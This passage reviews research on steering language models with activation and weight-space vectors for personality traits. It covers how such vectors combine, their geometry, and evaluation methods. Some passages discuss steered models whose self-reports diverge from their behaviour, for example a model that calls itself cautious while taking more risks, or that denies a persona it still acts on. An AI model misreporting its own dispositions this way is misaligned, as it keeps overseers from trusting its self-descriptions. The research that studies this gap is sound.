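The two largest effects, both with a d of 1.29, are weaker evidence than they look because they may reflect inaction more than independence. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help, even if it also uses no tools. Both vectors reduced persistence, which is the number of turns the model takes. Yap describes their effect as suppression, meaning that the model stopped asking for help but did nothing else instead. In the best condition for risk calibration, the model used no tools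 in 70 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent without steering.

The case for a shared axis is stronger for the autonomy vector, which raised the average number of tool calls other than questions to the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. But the measures are less independent than they appear. Autonomy and deference are opposites by definition, and a model that uses most of its calls to ask questions will also score low on tool use and risk. Anything that makes the model ask fewer questions can therefore raise several scores at once.

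Some differences between the traits remained. Under the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector at a coefficient of 3, 88 per cent were web searches. Yap acknowledges that richer measures might detect more specific effects. A random vector would be another useful control, but none of the 35 steered conditions included one. Some of the pushes were more than ten times the typical size of the activations, so it is possible that almost any push of that size would stop the model from asking for help.

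### Learning each vector after the others

Some remedies still aim for perpendicular vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) takes vectors for coordination and power, which have a correlation of 0.87, and transforms them to be perpendicular before steering. This is meant to let each trait move independently. If 0.87 is a cosine similarity, subtracting one vector's overlap with the other would leave only about half of its length, so not much of either trait is separate from the other. Given the results in LLaMA and Mistral, perpendicular vectors alone are also not good evidence of independent behaviour.

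Sequential Adaptive Steering, the method in *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, starts from a different diagnosis: a vector learned from an unsteered model may not fit activations that an earlier vector has already shifted. The method therefore learns the vectors in sequence:

1. For each trait, the researchers choose the layer where texts high and low in the trait are best separated relative to the spread within each group.
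2. They train a linear classifier on about 10,000 labelled texts to tell high from low, and use its weights as the first steering vector.
3. For the next trait, they add the first vector at random strengths while the model processes the texts, mix the results with unsteered activations, and train the second classifier on the mixture. Each later trait goes through the same process with all the earlier vectors.

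The random strengths separate the traits by making the position along the first vector vary for reasons unrelated to the second trait, so the second classifier learns to ignore that position. As a by-product, the resulting vectors were much closer to perpendicular. The order could still matter, since the first vector is found without accounting for the later ones.

The main test used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and a persona with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 rated each trait from 1 to 5. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, where lower is better.

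| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Vectors learned separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential vectors moved all three traits in the intended direction, three to six times as far as the separately learned vectors did, and damaged the text far less. Choosing the right layers was just as important, since using random layers had almost no useful effect. The damage was still considerable, with perplexity rising by 46 per cent, close to the researchers' limit of 50 per cent. Scores on two general tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, did not change.

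The similarities from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* allow a rough check of the diagnosis. All three traits barely moved with the separately learned vectors, whereas overlap alone should have weakened only extraversion. Based on those similarities, adding equal-length vectors for this persona would push about 0.3 along extraversion, 1.1 along neuroticism and 1.3 along low agreeableness. This tentatively suggests that shifted activations did more harm than overlap, though the similarities come from a different set of vectors.

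The conference version of *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* adds a test of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation on separately learned vectors. At a coefficient of 1, perplexity was 17.15 with orthogonalisation and 17.10 without it. Making the vectors perpendicular after training did not improve the quality of the text, whereas learning them in sequence did.

It is less clear how often the method produces the complete persona. The researchers write that the "Multi-Trait Success Rate" drops significantly without sequential learning, but their comparison gives only average scores for each trait, not this rate. The scores also come from self-descriptions of fewer than 15 words, one for each questionnaire item. For instance, when asked about having few artistic interests, a steered model called itself "a total diva". A model could reach high averages by sounding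 outgoing in some answers, anxious in others and disagreeable in the rest, without combining the three traits in any single answer.

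## Comparing a combined persona with the sum of its traits

The methods so far try to build a persona from trait vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* instead extracts the joint direction first, then measures how much of it the two single-trait vectors can reproduce. In Llama and Qwen, they reproduce more than 80 per cent of it. This result is weaker support for adding traits than it seems, because the way the researchers chose their characters would tend to produce a high figure even if the traits did not simply add.

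### Eight functions and 2,100 fictional characters

The traits come from a scheme loosely based on Carl Jung's *Psychological Types*. It has four functions, thinking (T), feeling (F), sensing (S) and intuition (N), each in an introverted (i) or extroverted (e) form. Ti means checking ideas for logical consistency and Ne means exploring possibilities, and a brainstorming assistant might need both.

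This scheme lacks psychometric support. Jung never devised a personality test, the eight-function version is based on a later theoretical work, and the questionnaire comes from an open-source software project. The researchers acknowledge the problem and use the functions only as labels for eight kinds of behaviour. Their results therefore concern eight questionnaire scores and may not apply to traits with stronger psychometric support.

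They built their dataset, NarrationDB, in three steps:

1. They took characters such as Jay Gatsby and Aladdin from an online quiz whose users had rated characters between pairs of opposite words. For each character, they kept ten words that fitted well and on which the ratings were precise.
2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used these words to write a short self-description in the character's voice.
3. The models under study (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT) read the self-description, played the character and rated the questionnaire's statements from 1 to 5. Each character then had a score from 0 to 100 on every function.

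The scoring formula weights statements that count towards a function at 70 per cent and statements that count against it at 30 per cent. A character who strongly agrees with everything therefore scores 70 on all eight functions, and one who strongly disagrees with everything scores 30. So a general tendency to agree raises all the scores together.

To extract a vector for one function, the researchers sorted the characters by their score on that function and took the top ten and bottom ten. The model played each of these characters while answering five open questions, such as how it would help someone with a personal problem. The vector was the difference in means between the two groups. For a joint direction, the researchers sorted the characters by the sum of two scores and followed the same steps.

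Steering with the single-function vectors changed the target score for all eight functions in all three models, mostly downwards. Llama scores 85.6 on Ne without steering, and the Ne vector could lower this to 47.7 but raise it only to 95.9. No function in any model rose by more than 10.8 points. The researchers steered with only one joint direction, Ti + Ne in Llama, and it moved both scores. They report each single vector's effect only on its own function, so the Ti vector alone might have moved Ne as well.

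### What the two vectors leave unexplained

The comparison uses least squares, which finds the two weights that bring a weighted sum as close as possible to the joint direction:

joint direction = w₁ × first vector + w₂ × second vector + residual

For Ti + Ne in Llama, the best weights are 0.93 and 0.25. The residual has a length of 0.37, compared with 1 for the joint direction.

The researchers repeated this for twelve pairs, each with one introverted and one extroverted function. As baselines, they used the same two vectors to fit the joint direction of an unrelated pair and to fit a random vector. The table gives the mean residuals and, in brackets, the share of squared length that the fit explains.

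| What the two vectors had to fit | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own joint direction | 0.38 (86%) | 0.35 (88%) | 0.19 (96%) |
| An unrelated joint direction | 0.77 (41%) | 0.77 (41%) | 0.38 (86%) |
| Random noise | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |

Least squares leaves a residual perpendicular to the fitted part, so by Pythagoras the explained share is 1 − residual². This holds only if the paper reports the residual's length rather than its square. If 0.38 were already a squared length, the fit would explain only 62 per cent.

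The paper describes the residual as a length, and its weights confirm this if the single-function vectors also have length 1. For Ni + Fe in Gemma, the weights are 1.48 and 0.54. Even if the two vectors pointed in opposite directions, their weighted sum would have length 0.94 and explain at least 88 per cent. The residual of 0.19 gives 96 per cent if it is a length, but 81 per cent, which is below that minimum, if it is a square. Converting each pair separately and then averaging gives 84, 87 and 93 per cent for the three models, slightly lower than the shares in the table.

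Ni + Te had the smallest residual in every model (0.24, 0.19 and 0.05), and Si + Ne had the largest (0.65, 0.60 and 0.68). For Si + Ne, the single vectors therefore do not account for 36 to 46 per cent of the joint direction.

The weights and residuals also determine the cosine similarity between the single vectors, again assuming that these have length 1. In Llama, it is about 0.67 for Ni and Te and −0.22 for Si and Ne. The fit is best where the two vectors point in much the same direction, so there is little to combine.

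The unrelated pairs show that the functions have much in common. If every vector partly separates characters who agree with most statements from those who don't, any pair of vectors would explain some of any joint direction. The gap between 86 and 41 per cent is therefore a fairer measure of success than the 86 per cent alone.

### Why the choice of characters favours a sum

Suppose that every character is either high or low on charm and either high or low on cruelty, with equal numbers of all four combinations. Suppose also that the third number in the activations tracks something found only in characters who are high on both, such as using charm to hurt people.

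| Characters | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Charming and cruel | (1, 1, 8) |
| Charming only | (1, 0, 0) |
| Cruel only | (0, 1, 0) |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) |

The charm vector is the average of the two charming groups minus the average of the other two, which is (1, 0, 4). The cruelty vector, calculated the same way, is (0, 1, 4). Their sum is (1, 1, 8), which equals the joint direction from "neither" to "charming and cruel". The residual is therefore zero, even though the third number changes only when both traits are present.

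When the groups are balanced, the two single-trait differences always add up to the joint difference, whatever the data and however the traits interact. Characters who are both charming and cruel are among the examples for both single-trait vectors, so anything special about them is included in both.

NarrationDB isn't balanced, and the researchers used only the most extreme characters, so the result holds only approximately for it. Even so, a small residual is poor evidence that a persona is the sum of its traits. A large residual is ambiguous too, because it could come from unbalanced groups or from the peculiarities of ten characters. Extracting the same vector from two different sets of characters would show how much of the residual is noise, but the paper reports no such check.

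A better test would exclude characters with both traits from the single-trait examples. In the table, "charming only" minus "neither" gives (1, 0, 0) and "cruel only" minus "neither" gives (0, 1, 0), so their sum is (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third number entirely. This test also better matches the question about filtered training data, because a model never trained on a charming and cruel character could not have learned the third number from one.

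### Gemma's joint directions and the missing steering test

Gemma has the smallest residuals, but the researchers warn against taking this as a sign that its traits combine better. For six of the twelve pairs, one weight is at most 0.15, so a single function accounts for most of what the fit explains.

A small residual can be misleading, as Ti + Ne shows. Its residual is only 0.06, with weights of 1.09 for Ti and 0.11 for Ne. If the vectors have length 1, it follows that the Ti and Ne vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of about −0.85. The joint direction is then almost identical to the Ti vector and has a similarity of about −0.8 with the Ne vector. Adding the joint direction would probably push the model away from Ne, one of the two functions it is supposed to raise.

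Sorting by a sum could cause this, because a character can have a high total without scoring high on both functions. If Ti scores varied much more between characters than Ne scores, the top ten would mostly be the characters with the highest Ti. Requiring a high score on each function would avoid the problem.

The least-squares fit also uses the joint direction to set the weights, and that direction would not be available to someone building an unseen persona. Without examples of the whole persona, an experimenter would probably start with equal weights. By the same arithmetic, an equal sum in Llama would explain about 78 per cent on average instead of 84, but only 60 per cent for Ti + Ne. In Gemma, an equal sum of Ti and Fe would explain roughly 20 per cent instead of 96, because those two vectors nearly cancel.

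The researchers acknowledge that they never steered a model with the fitted sum, so it isn't known whether the sum would have the same effect as the joint direction. The explained share can't settle this, because a small part of a vector can produce most of its effect. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues found this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), when they removed a component from vectors that made models take more risks in a game. The vectors became only 5 per cent shorter but lost 59 per cent of their effect. For a vector of length 1, the removed component would be about 0.31 long, which is less than the 0.38 that the fit leaves out in Llama.

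Yap found that almost perpendicular vectors can also have similar effects on behaviour. The simplest test would be to steer with the joint direction, then with the fitted sum at the same length, and compare the results. The joint direction might do better, because Subbiah and colleagues found that pairs of styles lost strength with every method they tested for combining single vectors.

### Self-report and behaviour under steering

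The Jungian study used the model's own questionnaire answers both to choose characters and to judge whether steering had worked. A higher Ti score shows that the model describes itself as more logical, but it may not reason any differently. Kocielnik and colleagues used risk-taking to test whether steering changes what a model does as well as what it reports.

The experiments steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each vector had the same strength in the game and the questionnaire. The two tasks took place in separate sessions so that responses in one could not influence responses in the other.

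- In the card game, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each card adds points, but a loss card ends the round with a penalty. In a second game, the model chooses how many times to pump up a balloon that may burst.
- One questionnaire measures the Big Five, and the researchers scored it for the profile typical of risk-takers: high openness and extraversion, and low scores on the other three. The other asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race.

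The study includes the random-vector control that the 53-trait audit lacked. The study counts an effect only if it exceeds 3.5 times the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors. The table gives median effects in units of that standard deviation.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |
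| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Vectors built from descriptions of a person passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of choices. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern, and putting the same descriptions in a prompt also moved self-report much more than choices, so weak steering can't be the whole explanation.

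Only the instructions affected both, and their effect on choices came largely from their wording. "Flip as many cards as possible" calls for a large number regardless of the model's attitude to risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for surface cues of this kind, about 32 per cent of the effect on choices remained, too little to pass the threshold. The vectors from the model's own choices kept only 7 per cent of their effect when moved from one game to another. They seem to represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than a general appetite for risk.

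Two of the Big Five vectors provide another comparison between a whole persona and a sum of traits. One was extracted from a description of the full risk-taker profile, and the other is the sum of five separate trait vectors. Both changed self-reports but not choices. However, each of the fifteen phrases in the full profile describes only one trait, so the vector extracted from it is also close to a sum by construction.

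### Combining a vector for choices with one for self-report

The vectors that move choices and those that move self-report are nearly perpendicular. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed one of each in varying proportions, with a share β between 0.3 and 0.7:

combined vector = (1 − β) × choice vector ± β × self-report vector

The result was then rescaled to a standard length. With a plus sign, choices and self-report moved in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent of cases, with a range of 69 to 89 per cent across models. For example, a model could describe itself as more cautious while turning over more cards.

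The combination worked in the sense that each part usually kept its own effect. However, the test counts only the direction of each change, and giving one part more weight weakened the other. As the self-report share rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the rate of opposite movements rose from 66 to 87 per cent, but the effect on the card game fell from 42 to 9 standard deviations. The percentages also leave out pairings of model and questionnaire where the self-report vector did not work on its own. Including them lowers the rate of opposite movements from 77 to 70.5 per cent.

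A steered model could therefore score high on both of a persona's traits in a questionnaire but act on neither. The reverse matters more when developers have tried to remove a persona, because the model may deny having the persona but still act like it.

### How much a questionnaire score can show

Studies of models without steering have found a similar gap. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that, in most models, self-reported traits predicted behaviour in the direction expected from humans no more often than chance. Questionnaires designed for humans are not the only cause, because the gap also appeared with 300 items written about typical model behaviour, such as refusing too often. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that models' answers to these items had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human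 ratings of their replies. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

One likely reason is that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that the items' wording lets a model recognise the trait and give a socially desirable answer, whereas everyday questions contain fewer such clues. Giving the model a demographic persona changed its questionnaire answers in human-like ways but did not change its answers to everyday questions in the same way. Even when self-report and behaviour agree, the cause may be trivial. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes agreement caused by a stable disposition from agreement caused by the model's earlier questionnaire answers still being in its context.

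These findings most weaken the Jungian steering results and the results from the short self-descriptions used to test Sequential Adaptive Steering. They matter less for *PERSONA*'s questionnaire results, which rest on answers about concrete situations, although a model that says how it would prepare for an interview is still describing its own behaviour. They matter least for traits such as sycophancy, where a flattering reply is itself the behaviour. Using judge models does not fully solve the problem. For responsiveness, one of Contreras's five factors, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings.

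The risk-taking study covers only one disposition and measures behaviour only as a single number in a described game with nothing at stake. In the balloon game, the models rarely replied with a bare number, so the scores are based on about 4 per cent of the probability the models assigned to possible replies. The study also did not test the full standard method for extracting persona vectors. The closest version used fixed questions written for the Big Five, took one reply per question and did not filter out refusals. A vector extracted with the full method might affect choices more.

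## Two working vectors whose sum does something else

In the experiments so far, most failures in combining traits were partial, with one trait weakening or bringing some of another along. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a stranger failure, in which two learned vectors each steer well for one task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. Testing the two vectors separately would not reveal this.

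His targets are the two properties Olah thought worth keeping from the linear representation hypothesis, intensity as scaling and composition as addition. There is one experiment for each:

- A single direction steers for four different tasks at four different coefficients. Each coefficient brings out its own task and none of the other three. If a longer vector meant more of the same feature, a larger coefficient would strengthen the first task instead of switching to another.
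- Two vectors steer for tasks 1 and 2. Their sum steers for task 3, when composition as addition predicts a mixture of tasks 1 and 2.

Hewitt ran these on common language models with common steering goals. One of the four tasks is to write with negative sentiment. For example, the model might write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a judge model classifies the result as negative or not. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work, but example replies tend to be a little positive anyway.

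### How a network can do this

Hewitt's results are possible because the later layers process an added vector non-linearly. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on transformer architecture, attributes most of this non-linearity to the multilayer perceptrons and the normalisation steps, and some to attention.

A toy perceptron is enough to produce Hewitt's second result. In it, *a* is the push along the first vector, *b* is the push along the second, and each unit outputs zero when its input is negative.

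| Steering | Unit 1: a − b | Unit 2: b − a | Unit 3: a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vector (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second vector (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (a = 1, b = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each unit triggers one task, the sum switches off the first two tasks and switches on the third. The first experiment is just as easy to imitate. If three units start to respond at pushes of 1, 2 and 3, and their outputs are added with weights of 1, −2 and 1, the total is 1 at a push of 2 and 0 at pushes of 1, 3 and 4. Another three units could together respond only around a push of 4, and so on for any number of tasks. Ordinary components can therefore produce what Hewitt reports, but this doesn't show that his models work this way inside.

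Ordinary steering vectors don't scale perfectly either. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle* points out that the usual coefficient changes both the activation's length and its angle. If the activation is (0, 10) and the vector is (10, 0), coefficients of 1, 2 and 4 turn the activation by 45, 63 and 76 degrees. Normalisation removes much of the change in length before the next layer, so each further increase in the coefficient has less effect. That could explain why a trait score levels off, but not why one direction serves four tasks.

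### How Hewitt makes the vectors

Calculating a difference in means does not show what will happen when the resulting vector is used at a coefficient of 3 or added to another vector.

Hewitt's vectors come from gradient descent, the method that also trains the models. It starts with some vector, adds it to the activations, and calculates how a small change to each of the vector's numbers would affect an objective. It then changes the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the objective and repeats this many times, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The objective is the likelihood of example replies that perform the task, with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two sets of predictions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Such a penalty usually keeps the steered model close to the original, so that the search doesn't produce a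 vector that makes the example replies likely but damages the model's other behavior.

The objective determines what the search can find. To get one direction for four tasks, the experimenter has to search for one that does well on all four, each at its own coefficient, and can adjust several thousand numbers in the vector to find it.

The search also has many possible solutions. jacob g w, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, found several steering vectors for very similar behaviours in one model, all perpendicular to one another. Suppose a vector *u* works for task 3. The search must then find a vector *v* that works for task 1 and whose remainder, *u* − *v*, works for task 2. Finding one would be a remarkable coincidence if only one vector worked for each task, but it is much less surprising if many do.

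Hewitt's experiments show that a model can contain two steering vectors that each work but whose sum does something else. They don't estimate how often this happens with vectors that were not chosen to produce it, or show that vectors for charm and cruelty, extracted by difference in means, would behave this way.

### Are learned vectors unnatural?

Hewitt expects the objection that his vectors are too artificial to count against the hypothesis, because it concerns features that the model itself uses, and a vector found by searching for strange behaviour may not be one. He replies that he sees no reason to call the alternatives more natural, since an average over activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object and nobody has settled what counts as a basic feature. He also argues that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better, preserve text quality and suffer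 less from crosstalk. He says anyone who considers naturalness essential should define it formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, which he accepts may be possible.

The claim about better steering is mostly right. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) compares several methods on AxBench, a large benchmark for steering models towards many kinds of concepts. The table gives scores for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (higher is better). The methods in the three middle columns are learned by gradient descent.

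| Model and layer | Difference in means | BiPO | Likelihood of examples | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |

Vectors trained to raise the likelihood of examples, the objective closest to Hewitt's, scored between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the difference in means. But BiPO, which trains a vector to widen the gap in probability between a reply that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite, did worse than the difference in means in three of the four settings. BiPO comes from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), one of the works that Hewitt cites to support the claim that learned vectors are better. Gradient descent evidently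 doesn't guarantee a good vector, and the objective matters at least as much. The earlier comparison on evil, sycophancy and hallucination was also mixed, since the difference in means narrowly beat the other fixed vectors in Qwen.

Even a large advantage in steering wouldn't settle whether a vector is natural, because a vector can produce a behaviour without being the model's own way of representing it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the difference in means is among the best methods for detecting a concept, although it steers poorly. This suggests one way to define a natural direction, as one that the model's activations move along when the concept occurs in ordinary text. A difference in means has some claim to meet this definition by construction, but a learned vector would need to be tested against it.

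The definition would be easy to test on Hewitt's first vector. A researcher could prompt the model to perform each of the four tasks without steering and measure how far its activations lie along the learned direction. If the activations for the four tasks fell near the four coefficients, the direction would be natural in this sense and the counterexample would be very strong. If the activations hardly moved along the direction, the vector would be pushing the model into states it doesn't reach without steering, and a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably set the counterexample aside.

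*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* offers a more formal candidate. It defines linear representation using counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept, and connects the definitions to both detection and steering. A direction that serves four unrelated tasks seems unlikely to qualify as the direction of any one concept. The definition can rule out such vectors, but experiments are still needed to test whether the remaining ones add up properly. The results for the 171 trait pairs suggest that many don't.

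Hewitt's argument refutes the common inference that a vector which steers well must be a feature and will therefore scale and add like one. Any safety case that rests on testing vectors one at a time fails too. His case against trait vectors as a class is weaker, and he grants that some directions may be truly linear. The defenders' distinction is plausible, but they have not yet shown that natural vectors are safe to add.

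His second experiment also reveals a gap in the trait-pair audit. Zeng and colleagues labelled each pair using only the scores for its two traits. If combining evil and sycophancy had given the model a different character, such as a sullen or pompous one, both scores would have dropped and they would have labelled the pair destructive. Rating the same replies for all 53 traits would show such a change without new steering.

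### Persona and task at the start of a reply

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied addition with differences that come from ordinary prompts, which makes them better candidates for natural vectors than Hewitt's. The question was how a model combines a persona with a task when it reads an instruction such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings". Xu used four prompts for each combination: a neutral persona with a neutral task, the persona alone, the task alone, and both. The neutral version asks "a thoughtful person" to advise someone facing a difficult decision. Subtracting its activation gives a persona effect and a task effect, and addition predicts:

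activation for both ≈ neutral activation + persona effect + task effect

Xu then let the model read the full prompt, overwrote its activation at one token and one layer with this prediction, and measured the KL divergence from the untouched model over the next ten tokens. Xu treats 0.1 as a rough limit for a substitution that leaves the output essentially unchanged. These are the medians for Gemma-2-2B-IT over four personas and three tasks:

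| Layer | Last token of the prompt | First token of the reply | Second token of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |

At the last token of the prompt, the figure rises to 1.371 by layer 18. Two small Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern, with medians between 0.016 and 0.031 at the earliest layer compared. A larger set of eight detailed personas and six tasks also showed it. In that set, the divergence in Gemma at layer 14 was 0.229 at the end of the prompt and 0.056 at each of the first two reply tokens.

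The sum is an approximation even where it works. In the larger set, the predicted and actual combined effects at the end of the prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.818 at layer 14, an angle of about 35 degrees. The persona and task effects had a similarity of only 0.171 to each other, so the match isn't just because those two effects point the same way.

However, a low divergence could also mean that the overwritten activation hardly matters, because the persona text is still in the prompt and later layers can draw on it again. Consistent with this, addition works best in the early layers, where the most layers remain to correct a bad substitution, and worst in the late ones. Overwriting the same activation with the neutral one would show how much of the low divergence is due to the sum, but Xu reports no such comparison for the divergence figures.

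Xu's test of longer replies makes this worry more serious. Xu counted how many of 24 replies, each 80 tokens long, contained at least one word typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for a software engineer. The count was 16 for the untouched model, 14 with the predicted sum, and 15 with the persona effect subtracted at the same place. Xu presents the 14 as support for addition, but the test can't show whether the reconstruction worked, because subtracting the persona effect scored slightly higher than reconstructing it. Only deleting the persona from the prompt made a real difference, reducing the count to one.

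#### Why the sum can't replace the prompt

Xu also tried the substitution in a prompt without the persona text, so the model couldn't rely on that text. If the sum carried the whole persona, the output should have come close to that of the full prompt, but the median divergence fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Substituting the real activation from the full prompt instead of the sum lowered it only to 2.64. Overwriting three to nine layers at once gave results from 2.81 to 3.04.

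The real activation closed only about 13 per cent of the gap, so a perfect prediction would have done no better. The sum closed about 7 per cent. Errors in the addition therefore explain only a small part of the failure. The rest comes from trying to fit a persona into a single token.

Attention explains why that doesn't work. As a transformer processes a prompt, each layer stores information about every token in the key-value cache, and the model uses this information to generate each new token of the reply. If the prompt tells the model to answer as a counsellor and includes the words "active listening", those words can directly influence both the fifth token of the reply and the fiftieth. A change at the last token of the prompt doesn't alter the stored information about earlier tokens, which in the test prompt still describe "a thoughtful person".

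Standard steering avoids part of this problem because it adds the vector at every token of the reply, so Xu's negative result isn't evidence that steering can't sustain a persona. The positive result is also hard to extend to traits, because a persona mostly determines how the model speaks and a task mostly determines what it writes, whereas charm and cruelty have conflicting effects on the same sentence.

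## Combining traits learned by separately trained models

*PERSONA* added together vectors that all came from one model, prompted to show each trait in turn. Researchers can separate the sources further by training a separate copy of a model on each trait and combining what the copies learned. The combined persona is then unseen only in that its parts come from separate sources.

### Subtracting one model from another

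Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each pole of the Big Five, on 10,000 dialogues per copy. Each run took about 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors. They then computed a weight-space trait vector for each copy and added it to the original model:

trait vector = parameters after fine-tuning − parameters before

new parameters = original parameters + coefficient × trait vector

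Adding a vector to the original model with a coefficient of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned copy. A coefficient of 0.5 gives a model halfway between the two, and a coefficient of 2 goes twice as far from the original. To combine traits, five vectors were added at once, one for each dimension. Each dimension has two poles, so the ten vectors can produce 32 different personalities, which would otherwise take 32 training runs.

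The models answered the 44-item Big Five questionnaire in the style of an interview, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. With one vector at a time, the ratings correlated with the coefficient at above 0.9, and agreeableness ratings ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. With all five vectors, the average correlation fell to 0.58, which Sun and colleagues attribute to interference.

These two figures are hard to compare. The single-trait models used coefficients up to 2.0, but the five-trait models used only 0.1 to 0.4, because the merged models followed instructions less well once the five coefficients added up to more than 2. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the traits don't interfere with each other. If ratings rise linearly with the coefficient and the scatter is constant, a correlation of 0.95 over the wide range becomes about 0.57 over the narrow one. The researchers already have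 single-trait models with coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4, so they could check how much of the drop comes from combining traits.

### Reducing conflicts between parameter changes

Separate training runs can change the same parameter in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues tried two existing remedies:

- TIES sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and merges only the changes in that direction. If training for extraversion raises a parameter by 0.5 and training for calmness lowers it by 0.3, plain addition gives 0.2, while TIES keeps 0.5.
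- DARE sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. If it drops half of them, changes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 might become 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0. Two vectors treated this way both change only about a quarter of the parameters.

The table gives the average correlations of the five traits' intended strength with the questionnaire ratings and with the vocabulary of 300-word self-introductions. For comparison, it includes results for prompts with trait adjectives and for a method that adjusts individual neurons linked to a trait while the model runs.

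| Method | Llama: ratings | Qwen: ratings | Llama: vocabulary | Qwen: vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.548 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 | 0.209 | 0.103 |
| DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| TIES and DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.282 | 0.248 |
| Adjusting neurons | 0.429 | 0.327 | 0.209 | 0.231 |
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.883 | 0.289 | 0.364 |

DARE helped in both models, while TIES alone barely changed the ratings in Llama and did much worse than plain addition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Prompting beat every merge on the questionnaire. Part of its lead may again come from a wider range, since the prompts went as far as "very" outgoing while the coefficients stopped at 0.4.

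It isn't obvious why DARE helps. On average it leaves the total change to each parameter the same, so it doesn't remove the overlap from the sum. Dropping half of the changes halves the cosine similarity between two vectors, but only because enlarging the remaining changes makes both vectors longer. The researchers also chose the drop rate by comparing correlations of the same kind, which may slightly exaggerate the improvement.

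### What the ten vectors have in common

Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 across their ten vectors, apparently even between opposite poles. By contrast, the activation vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions. If the vectors for high and low extraversion point partly the same way, they must contain a good deal besides extraversion. All ten copies of the model were trained on the same kind of dialogue, so they probably all learned to chat like a person.

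Subtracting the vectors from the original Llama model makes this visible. The table gives the rating for the trait in question.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Minus the "high" vector | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Minus the "low" vector | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

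The researchers write that subtracting a "low" vector raised the trait, but their figures show that it lowered all five traits. This would make sense if each vector consisted of a part common to all the vectors and a part specific to its trait. On that assumption, removing the common part lowered the ratings by about 1 point on average, while removing the trait-specific part moved them only about 0.4 points in the intended direction. The replies fit this explanation, because the models began to say things like "As an AI, I do not have feelings" even though the system prompt told them to imagine being a real person.

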